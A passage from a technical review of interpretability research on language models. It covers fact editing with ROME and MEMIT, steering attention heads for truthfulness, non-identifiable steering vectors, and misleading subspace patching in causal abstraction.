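Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. This is partly a dispute about what counts as knowledge. If knowledge has to survive a change of wording, then ROME didn't change the model's knowledge, but the MLPs may still play a part in storing it. For similar reasons, neither a successful edit nor a failed one shows whether the fact was stored at the edited site.

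Hase and colleagues suggest that understanding a model's mechanisms better may not always help us change its behaviour. But Niu and colleagues think it would help, provided the understanding covered attention and the rest of the circuit as well as the MLPs.

### Do edits overwrite the old fact or mask it?

ROME is designed to overwrite the edited layer's output for the key k, so that the layer returns v instead of Wk. But if other layers also contribute to the old answer, they will continue to do so, and v has to outweigh their contributions. The old fact would then still be in the network alongside the new one.

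Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that setting a single set of weights in the edited layer to zero can undo many different edits. They used 3,000 edits to train a mask that selects these weights. The training favored masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one, removed few weights, and kept the model's predictions close to the original's. The mask removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's weights, depending on the model and the editing method (ROME or MEMIT). On 1,700 edits not used in training, the edited models preferred the old answer in 68% to 82% of cases with the mask, compared with at most 7.2% without it.

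A mask that is the same for every fact can't contain the old answers, so the remaining weights must have supplied them. To see how the edits had hidden the old answers, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer added to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited MLP's contribution 35 times larger than normal. Attention in later layers then added far more than usual to the new answer's score, while the later MLPs behaved much as they had for the original fact. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) had examined excessive attention to the edited subject as a reason edits damage unrelated knowledge. Holmov and colleagues argue that this excessive attention is what makes the edits work.

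They infer from the shared mask that all the edits rely on one mechanism in the network. A simpler explanation may be that ROME's formula puts its largest changes in the same places each time, so one mask can reverse many edits. In the worked example, ROME changed the second weight ten times as much as the first, because C⁻¹ enlarges changes to weights whose inputs seldom vary. Setting the second weight to zero leaves (1.18, 0), which returns 1.18 for k, close to the original 1. The same mask would undo ten-elevenths of any edit to a key with two equal coordinates. When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask on during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. This shows that ROME needs those weights, but another method might not. On either explanation, much of the old information survived the edit.

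Other findings suggest that the original fact survives the edit. Holmov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xie and colleagues in which edited models returned to the original fact when given adversarial prompts. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* lists this "superficial editing" among the field's unsolved problems.

The old fact can also persist in another language. Verma and colleagues edited facts in Llama-3.1-8B in English, then checked in several languages how often the new answer became more probable than the old one. With AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT designed to protect existing knowledge, it did so in 97.0% of cases in English and 89.6% in German, but only 58.7% in Hindi and 57.9% in Chinese. The edit therefore did not replace everything the model had on the subject, either because the model stores such facts partly by language or because the edit did not fully change a common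 store.

### What the new answer depends on

An edit may leave the old fact in place, and it may also fail to store the new one as a fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues compare editing with adversarial attacks in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), since both look for the smallest change that produces a chosen output. They suspected that edits succeed through similar shortcuts, and tested nine editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, with questions that earlier evaluations had left out.

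One example from Liu and colleagues changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. A model that has learned this should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". After MEMIT had edited Llama-3-8B on facts from CounterFact, the model gave the new answer to 98.2% of the ordinary prompts, but also to 69.4% of the negated ones. They then edited the model with negated statements, such as that her mother tongue is *not* English. When prompted without the negation, the model gave the answer that the edit had negated 81.5% of the time.

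This is suggestive, but it doesn't show how much of the problem the edits caused, because the main results include no unedited model. An unedited model could also sensibly write "not English" about a French actress. Liu and colleagues say that every method collapsed on all four of their datasets, but on one of them, Wiki-CounterFact, the edited Llama gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of negated prompts. The result for edits with negated statements is stronger evidence, because there the model learned a sentence and then asserted its opposite.

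In their other test, the model had to judge whether the new statement was true or false. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 93.4% of the CounterFact prompts but judged only 37.3% of the corresponding statements correctly, when guessing would have got about half right. Many of these judgements apparently still depended on the old fact or on something else the edit hadn't changed.

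After an edit, the new answer may depend mainly on the subject rather than on the whole statement. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, made edits such as changing the founder of Microsoft to Steve Jobs, then asked other questions about the same subject, such as when Microsoft was founded. In GPT-J, ROME raised the average probability of the edited answer to these questions from 0.63% to 54.15%. For questions about the same relation but a different subject, such as who founded Amazon, it rose only from 0.31% to 2.51%. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models. After editing with MEMIT, versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen preferred the edited answer to the correct one for 70% to 75% of questions about another property of the subject,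 compared with 18% to 21% of questions about another subject.

Much of this happens because an ordinary language model computes the hidden state at "Microsoft" without using any later token, so the state is the same whether the prompt continues with "was founded by" or "was founded in". The edited layer receives the same key in both cases and returns the same v, which ROME computed to make "Steve Jobs" probable.

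The unedited network has the same restriction. If Meng and colleagues are right about how it recalls facts, the MLPs retrieve several properties of Microsoft at that token, and later attention selects the one relevant to the prompt. A precise edit would change the founder and leave that selection to the later layers. Instead, v often makes the network output "Steve Jobs" whichever property the prompt is about.

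## How many other edits would have had the same effect?

ROME could rewrite a fact at nearly every layer of GPT-J, so its success at one layer was poor evidence that the layer stored the fact. The same doubt applies to any edit when many others would work equally well. The others might change a different place, change the same place in a different direction, or fit a different causal model.

### Truthful answers from random heads

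Wang and Veitch looked for alternatives to inference-time intervention (ITI), a three-step method from 2023 for making a model's answers more truthful. They applied ITI to Alpaca-7B using TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

1. Run the model on questions paired with truthful and false answers, and record the output of each of its 1,024 attention heads.
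2. For each head, train a probe to tell the truthful answers from the false ones. Choose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each chosen head, find the direction from its average output for false answers to its average output for truthful ones. Add a vector in this direction to the head's output each time the model generates a token.

Wang and Veitch also steered 16 random heads in this way, and repeated this with 16 different random sets. They scored answers by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness, since a model can avoid falsehoods by saying very little. Steering the chosen heads produced much higher scores than steering the random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect.

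The comparison was biased against the random heads, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the chosen heads are special. The probes and the steering vectors both depend on how a head's outputs differ between truthful and false answers. If those outputs hardly differ, the probe is inaccurate and the steering vector is mostly noise. The random heads may therefore have failed because the edits to them were bad.

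A fairer comparison uses the best edit available at each set of heads. To find it, Wang and Veitch paired a truthful answer y⁺ to each question with a false answer y⁻, and measured how far an edit shifted the model towards the truthful one:

m = log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))

where p is a probability in the edited model and p₀ the same probability in the original. They then trained the edit to minimise the average of (m − 1/(2τ))². With the values of τ that they tried, from 0.1 to 0.5, the target for m lay between 5 and 1. A finite target gives training no reason to keep pushing once the model prefers the truthful answer by enough.

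The edit is a rank-one change to the matrix that maps the heads' outputs into the residual stream. Like ROME's edit, it adds a vector scaled by a · o, where o here is the concatenated outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. To confine the edit to the chosen heads, Wang and Veitch write the added vector as Σ Wᵢbᵢ, where Wᵢ is head i's part of the matrix, and set bᵢ to zero for all the other heads. This is equivalent to adding (a · o) bᵢ to the output of each chosen head. Training determines a and the remaining vectors bᵢ.

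With these edits, the random heads did about as well as the chosen ones, even though the same random heads had seemed useless before. Both sets came close to the result of training rank-one edits at all the heads at once, which is what Wang and Veitch mean by aligning the full model.

They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the full model, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the 24 were typical, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would match the full model, although with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be from 70 to 430.

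The experiment confines only the vectors bᵢ to the chosen heads. The strength a · o can depend on every head in the layer, so an edit that writes through a random head may get its information about the question from other heads, possibly including the probed ones. The results show that an edit doesn't have to write at the probed heads, but they don't show that it can work without reading from them.

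### Why a single head can be enough

The success of single heads is less surprising given that all heads write to the same residual stream. A head in Alpaca-7B outputs 128 numbers, which its part of the output matrix turns into a vector of 4,096. The head can therefore write any vector in a 128-dimensional subspace of the stream.

Suppose later layers produce more truthful answers when the stream moves in one particular direction. If a head's slice is oriented at random, the squared cosine between that direction and the closest vector in the slice is 128/4,096, or 1/32, on average, which gives a cosine of about 0.18. For small edits, an edit through this head would therefore need to be about 5.7 times as long as one pointing straight in the useful direction to move the output equally far.

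Wang and Veitch's training doesn't penalise the length of the edit vector, so a longer vector can make up for a badly placed head. Their edits are low-rank and change few heads, but they are not minimal-change edits when change is measured by vector length. Penalising length would rule out some heads and favour those whose matrices point in a useful direction, but these need not be the heads that make the unedited model truthful.

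### Many directions at one site

Choosing the site in advance still leaves many possible edits. In the earlier worked example, the output was z = w · h with w = (1, 2), and three different edits raised z by 1. Every edit that does this has the form

d = (0.2, 0.4) + s (2, −1)

for some number s, because (2, −1) is perpendicular to w and has no effect on z. The shortest edit has s = 0, and the natural change, (1, 0), has s = 0.4.

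*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) applies the same reasoning to steering. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every token's score with respect to every entry of the hidden state. Adding a small multiple αv of a steering vector v changes the scores by about αJv. The null space of J consists of the vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Adding α(v + v₀) for any such v₀ also changes the scores by about αJv, so we cannot determine from the model's outputs whether v or v + v₀ is the "right" steering vector.

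Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The layers before and after the edit are differentiable almost everywhere.
- The prompts are varied enough for different values of the trait, such as formality, to produce different hidden states.
- J has a rank of at least one, so that steering can have some effect.

It concludes that, to a linear approximation, infinitely many vectors are equivalent to any given v. However, besides these assumptions, the proof needs J to have a null space, which isn't guaranteed because a vocabulary has many more tokens than a hidden state has entries. J also varies from prompt to prompt, and v₀ has to be in its null space for every prompt. So the theorem shows that steering vectors are not unique *if* the later layers ignore the same direction on every prompt.

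To estimate how many directions the later layers ignore, Venkatesh and Kurapath counted those along which hidden states vary noticeably. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they found only 57 to 63 out of 4,096, and they treat the rest as inert. But a direction can matter a lot even if hidden states vary little along it, like the variable R in the made-up network that chose between "is" and "are". Their sample of 200 prompts also limits the count to 199 if each prompt supplies one hidden state. The FishBack measurements in GPT-2 Small are better evidence because they concern how sensitive the output is to changes in the hidden state. They show that some directions affect the output far less than others, but they don't show that any direction has zero effect.

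Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested whether changing a steering vector changes its effect. They steered Llama and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards five traits, including formality and politeness, and then added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each steering vector. On average, this shifted a classifier's score for the trait by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. By convention, a shift below 0.2 is negligible. When they tried 50 perpendicular directions for each trait, the average shift ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and it exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of model and trait.

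Outputs can differ even when trait scores are similar. In a further test, the added vector was the same length as the steering vector. Steering had moved Qwen's token scores by a distance of 44 to 113, depending on the trait, and the added vector moved them by another 41 to 118, so it was not in the null space.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length moved the scores even further. In Qwen, the ratio of the two distances was about 0.7 for every trait. Geometry alone predicts this ratio, because adding a perpendicular vector of length L moves the hidden state by L, while the swap moves it by about √2 L, and 1/√2 is about 0.71. In Llama, the ratio was lower, between 0.47 and 0.68.

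They also compared two ways of finding a steering vector, the average difference between contrasting prompts and the direction of greatest variance. The two vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosines from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sign of a direction of greatest variance is arbitrary, so it should steer towards the trait in some cases and away from it in others. Two vectors that barely affected the trait would also produce similar scores.

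How many edits count as equivalent depends on how much of the output has to match. If an edit to a state of 4,096 numbers only has to change one score by a given amount, then to a linear approximation it can still vary in 4,095 independent directions. Each additional independent score that has to match removes one of those directions.

Limiting the length of edits also reduces the number of alternatives. If an edit raises a linear score by a given amount and is at most k times as long as the shortest edit that does so, its cosine with the readout direction is at least 1/k. The squared cosines of mutually perpendicular vectors with any one direction add up to at most 1, so at most k² of these edits can be mutually perpendicular. The maximum is four at twice the shortest length and 400 at twenty times.

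### What would make one of them the network's own?

If the natural change produces the target output and the network is linear after the edited layer, the shortest edit in this set is the natural change minus its component in the null space. In the worked example, the natural change is (1, 0) and its component along (2, −1) is (0.8, −0.4), so the shortest edit is (0.2, 0.4).

On this account, the shortest edit is the natural change without the parts that are irrelevant to the output the researcher measured. Another output, or the same output on another prompt, may depend on those parts.

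A better reason to call an edit the network's own is that later layers process the edited value as they would one the network had computed. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested for this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves through a system with eight states, writing down each state as it went. Each state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They edited the model's hidden state at the token for this bit so that it encoded the opposite value, and left the text unchanged.

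In two versions of the system, the model's next bit followed from the edited value in 80% and 91% of cases. Changing the next move changed the prediction accordingly. An edit that only pushed the model towards a particular answer would not have had this effect.

For the first system, Shih and colleagues also built a function vector, a steering vector made from the average outputs of selected heads. It produced the target state in 64% of new cases, not far below the 80% for the other edit. But the two edits had a typical cosine of only 0.25, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions used by the other edit. They acknowledge that later layers might still convert one into the other, but the similar success rates do not show that this happens.

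### Matching any network to any algorithm

A causal abstraction requires the network and the causal model to give matching results over a range of interventions. This may leave fewer alternatives, depending on how freely the researcher can pair the two.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) does the pairing with an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites a hidden state h as a new list of numbers. The experimenter assigns some of these numbers to a variable, replaces them with their values from a source run, and uses φ⁻¹ to turn the list back into a hidden state. Training adjusts φ until the network's outputs match the causal model's. Normally φ has to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, *any* algorithm for a task is an abstraction of a network under five conditions:

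1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
3. At every layer, there is some hidden state that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The choice between "is" and "are" shows roughly why. Let φ put the subject's number in the first entry of the list, and enough information to identify the input in the rest. Replacing "singular" with "plural" in the list for "The key to the cabinets" gives a list that no real input produces. We can therefore choose φ so that φ⁻¹ maps this list to any unused hidden state, and condition 3 guarantees that one of these leads to "are". φ then contains the rule for choosing the verb, whether or not the network uses such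 a rule.

Sutter and colleagues also tested this on a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of vectors both match or both differ. With rotations, the fit to the expected algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in the first two. With a non-linear φ, itself a neural network, the fit was nearly perfect in all three. Even when the small network had random weights, φ could make it match the algorithm on over 80% of exchanges.

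They repeated the test on Pythia language models, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed variable was the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear φ, models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly, although they could not do the task and so did not meet condition 5.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable φ exists, but not that training will find one that works on new inputs. In the small network, a third algorithm that copies the first vector never scored above about 50%, even with a non-linear φ. When φ was trained on only 1,000 examples, it could fit this algorithm almost perfectly on those examples, but not on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues tested the language models on names that had not appeared in training, they could no longer match the random model,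 which had not learned the task, to the algorithm. The trained model, which had learned the task, still matched it perfectly with a non-linear φ and fairly well with a rotation.

### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the fit with rotations improved during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most complex map fitted from the start. Simple maps may also be enough. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. Some small recurrent networks do, however, and researchers who search only with linear maps are unlikely to find such cases.

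Even a fairly simple map can find variables that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. They tested Pythia-1b for a made-up rule that "man" takes "is" and "woman" takes "are". The model follows no such rule, but exchanging the supposed variable still changed the verb's number. The map had combined a direction that distinguishes the subjects by gender with another that affects the verb. Rotations alone were much less effective.

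The same kind of map found a more plausible variable in Llama-3.1-8B, the digit carried when adding two-digit numbers. Exchanging it could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Yet removing both dimensions the map found only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that those dimensions aren't necessary, though the model may still use them, since networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

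### Might the variable be in several places?

We would also expect many edits to succeed if the network stored the same variable in many places, since each edit might change a real copy. One head could then carry truthfulness without being its only location.

This reply would be more convincing for Alpaca-7B if probes had been accurate at the five heads where edits succeeded. None was very accurate, so a shared route into the residual stream seems a better explanation than five copies of the variable. A direct test would be to remove the supposed copies one at a time and then all together. If they are copies, removing all of them should do far more damage than removing any one.

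In one of the two systems Shih and colleagues studied, cutting a single attention connection removed 94% of the edit's effect on the next state. In the other, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, but four connections together accounted for about 69%, so a search for one indispensable component would have missed this arrangement. The edited variable occupied only one or two dimensions in both systems, so a network can store a variable compactly but use it through several routes.

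Removing components can also reveal differences that steering misses. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied heads that attend to the relevant part of an image in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. They used 12 methods to select 100 heads each, then forced each set to attend to a chosen region. None of the 12 sets steered the answer significantly better than random heads from the same layers. But stopping the two best sets from attending to the image lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12. Doing the same to random sets had almost no effect, so the model relied on the heads in the two best sets more than on others.

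### Edits that leave less room for choice

Wang and Veitch's optimised edits still worked slightly better at the probed heads than at other heads on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed truthful and false answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that the probed heads might be special for what the model "knows", though not for what it writes, but they caution that the evidence isn't rigorous. The advantage deserves some weight because the training objective also concerns the probabilities of fixed answers. But the advantage was smaller than with the original steering vectors, and it doesn't show that truthfulness is found only at those heads.

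Differences between heads can be much larger when the researcher doesn't design the edit. In whole-state patching, the new value comes from the network itself, so no training could make a poorly placed head succeed. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) used this approach on models that had abandoned the right answer after a persuasive message. Replacing one head's output with its value from a run without the message recovered 67% of the lost probability in Llama, 73% in Gemma and 57% in OLMo. In Qwen, two heads recovered about 35% each.

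*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) patched heads in models that had to report where in a list the experimenters had altered their hidden states. Patching most heads had almost no effect, but patching a few in one layer had a large effect. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen, these few included heads with the same layer and head numbers as in the persuasion study. If both studies used the same versions of the models, these heads probably help to select an item from a list, which both tasks require. Patching alone would not have justified calling them "persuasion heads" or "introspection heads".

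However, fixed edits don't always work better on heads chosen for their causal effect than on random heads. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reports that steering random heads did not reproduce the gains from steering the chosen ones, but Kadir and Sonntag found no such difference with their fixed method. In their tests, the steering scores of individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a comparison with just one random set could have made the same chosen heads look either unusually effective or no better than random.

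## Can an edit produce an effect that the network does not produce by itself?

Whole-state patching inserts a value that the network computed, so the researcher can't tailor that value to the output they want. But it replaces the entire state, so it can't show which part mattered. Subspace patching replaces only the part of the state that lies along one or a few directions, and the smallest edit in this sense is the one that uses the fewest directions. However, researchers have to choose the directions, and they often do so by training them until the output changes as intended.

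### Patching along a direction

Let h be the hidden state in the base run, u the natural change (the source run's state minus h), and v a direction of length 1. Patching along v turns h into

h + (v · u) v.

The new state matches the source along v and the base in every direction perpendicular to v. Patching several mutually perpendicular directions requires one such term for each. With as many directions as the state has entries, the terms add up to u, and the result is whole-state patching.

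DAS, which Atticus Geiger and others introduced in 2023, learns the directions by training a rotation that separates the proposed variable from the rest of the state. Training starts from a random rotation and adjusts it to raise the network's probability for the output that the causal model predicts, while the network's weights stay fixed. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

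Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, explain why a method like distributed alignment search (DAS) is needed. Exchanging the values of individual neurons assumes that each neuron has its own role, but a network may spread a variable over many neurons. In one small network, DAS found the expected algorithm exactly, but only in directions that combined neurons.

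A patch along one direction can alter things that the natural change leaves alone, even though it looks like part of that change. Suppose the natural change is u = (1, 0) and the patch direction v points halfway between the two axes. The patch adds (0.5, 0.5), so it moves the second coordinate, which was the same in both runs. Patching along the perpendicular direction adds (0.5, −0.5), and the two patches together give (1, 0) because their changes to the second coordinate cancel. A successful patch along one direction therefore shows that nothing else had to change for the edit to work, but the natural change may produce the effect through a different mechanism.

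### Switching on a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how patching along a direction can mislead. They call a direction *disconnected* if changing the state along it never affects the output. A direction is *dormant* if changing the state along it can affect the output, but ordinary inputs hardly vary along it in a way that matters. Patching along a disconnected direction does nothing. Patching along a dormant direction also does nothing, because the base and source runs match there. But patching along a direction that mixes the two can have a large effect, because the runs differ along the disconnected part and the patch turns some of that difference into movement along the dormant part.

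Their example is a network with three hidden neurons that outputs its own input. For an input x, the neurons are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. So h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the input to the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| Patched part | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
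| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch gives the same output as patching h₃ but leaves h₃ unchanged. The output rises because h₂ is now 2, though it is always 0 on ordinary inputs.

### One direction in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the model should complete "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave some milk to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but the earlier work had found no significant contribution from it.

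They used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names in that MLP's neurons, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched along each direction to try to make the model choose the repeated name, and measured how far this lowered the logit difference, which is the score of the right name minus that of the repeated one. A fall of more than 100% means the model preferred the repeated name on average.

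| Patched part | Fall in logit difference | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The minus sign means that patching the whole MLP raised the logit difference by 8%, making the right name slightly more likely relative to the wrong one. Patching only the single direction lowered the logit difference by a large amount. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the direction's disconnected part, which can't affect the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream passed both comparisons.

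The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect its output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange, Geiger and colleagues, 2024, conference version) argues that dormant pathways should therefore be common. Suppose an early component sends a signal to a later one, and an MLP between them plays no part. The MLP still reads the signal from the residual stream, so some direction in its neuron activity varies with the signal. Its output matrix can usually write any vector to the residual stream, so a change along some other direction could imitate the signal. A search for a successful patch can combine these two directions.

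Another explanation is that the MLP carries the order of the names in two subspaces whose effects normally cancel, and that the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. Their best evidence is that they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which training can't have given a role in the task.

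They found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, they trained one direction in an MLP to change an answer, for example to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The patches worked, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole MLP. They also proved that, for any such patch, some rank-one weight edit has the same effect on the MLP's output at the patched token. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME can rewrite a fact at nearly every layer, since the edit may open a pathway that the network doesn't use to recall the fact.

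### Is the effect an illusion?

Wu and colleagues object to the word "illusion". They think such effects reflect how networks distribute information over neurons, and argue that the test for a disconnected part would also reject good explanations. In the three-neuron network, removing the disconnected part of the h₃ direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so even the supposedly faithful direction loses 80% of its effect.

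That result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of 0.45. The formula for patching requires a direction of length 1, and if we rescale the remainder, the output is 5 again. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the discrepancy larger. But the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ now passes the test too. The output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), so removing the disconnected part of either direction and rescaling gives the same vector. The test can't separate good from bad directions in this network, though it can in an MLP whose output depends on 768 independent directions.

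Another reason the small network can't settle the dispute is that its labels are artificial, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. Rotating the hidden layer makes the misleading direction take the role of h₃. Wu and colleagues similarly note that there are two ways to describe how a network computing x − x + x copies its input. In a transformer, a rotation that hid the distinction would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate components.

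Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2 Small. The model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time, so they interpret a patch that reverses only 4.2% of predictions as finding nothing. They add that the logit difference can fall by half without changing a prediction, for instance if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that several components of a circuit may each contribute part of the signal, and that three with this much effect would together reverse the answer. Wu and colleagues' points are fair, but a consistent 46.7% fall in the logit difference still needs an explanation, and patching the whole MLP shows that the MLP's usual contribution doesn't explain it.

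Their criticism of the experiments on facts is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, so it may not show how the model recalls facts in general. Makelov and colleagues accept some of this in the conference version, where they report that the effect seems strongest when training overfits a small dataset. The criticism applies less to the experiments on names, where they tested the directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

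Wu and colleagues would count well-supported cases as evidence of "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". This is reasonable if the claim is only that GPT-2 would respond to such a signal from the MLP. But the effect of −8% is evidence against the claim that the MLP supplies the signal when GPT-2 does the task.

### When one direction does more than the whole state

The direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream, which may seem to make it especially good evidence. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that this doesn't follow. If w is the gradient of the output with respect to the state, then to first order (ignoring curvature) patching along v changes the output by

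(v · u)(w · v).

The first factor is how far the patch moves the state, and the second is how strongly the output responds. Summing this product over a full set of perpendicular directions gives w · u, the first-order effect of patching the whole state. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger first-order effect than patching the whole state only if the effects of the other directions add up to a negative number.

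In their example, the natural change is u = (1, 0) and the gradient is w = (1, 1).

| Patched part | Change to the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along u | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Halfway between u and w | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Perpendicular to the previous direction | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The best single direction has its extra effect because it raises the second coordinate, which is the same in both runs. The perpendicular direction pulls the output back only because it lowers that coordinate again. The direction along u isolates the variable perfectly and has an effect of 1, so the larger effect of the best single direction doesn't mean that it isolates the variable more cleanly.

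If we change the gradient to (0, 1), the output no longer depends on the first coordinate. Whole-state patching then has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between u and w has an effect of 0.5. This is the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues describe, so it comes from the same geometry as the excess over whole-state patching.

For an angle θ of less than 90° between u and w, the best direction lies halfway between them, and its effect relative to that of the whole state is

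½ (1 + 1/cos θ).

At 45° this is 1.207, and at 80° it is about 3.4. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the last hidden state, in tasks with two possible answers. A trained direction could therefore produce a much larger effect than the network produces by itself.

### What the training objective adds

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last hidden state, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input, which they call the total effect. In one task, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to complete a movie review with "great" or "terrible", and patching along one DAS direction moved the answer 2.98 times as far as replacing the whole review.

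DAS with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of the 1,168 combinations of task and model analysed. Its typical effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total, depending on the model. Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the patched model assigns the target answer a probability of 1, so minimising it favours a larger effect even after the patch has matched the network's own effect.

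They then started from the same initial directions and changed only the objective, to the squared difference between the patch's effect and the total effect, which penalises overshooting as well as undershooting. The median distance from the total effect was now 3.0%. This is good evidence that the excess came mainly from the objective, since the network, the inputs and the kind of patch were the same.

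Alternatively, the natural change may include a second feature that pushes the output the other way, and DAS may do better than whole-state patching by leaving that feature out. In one set of agreement tasks, the source and base subjects differed in both number and noun, as with "senators" and "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number differed, and DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 combinations of model and task. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out some other feature of the plural form.

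At earlier sites, whole-state patching usually has less than the total effect, because other positions also carry information. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared whole-state patching with DAS at 18,221 combinations of layer and part of the sentence in the six smallest models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when another part of the sentence was patched with it. These DAS effects were mostly small, with a median of 0.04 times the total effect.

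Much of the excess came from changes in attention. In the movie review, patching the verb's whole state at layer 10 produced 9% of the total effect, while DAS produced 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their base-run values, 89% of the DAS effect disappeared. The learned direction had made the last word attend more to the verb. Across all sites, the same procedure removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

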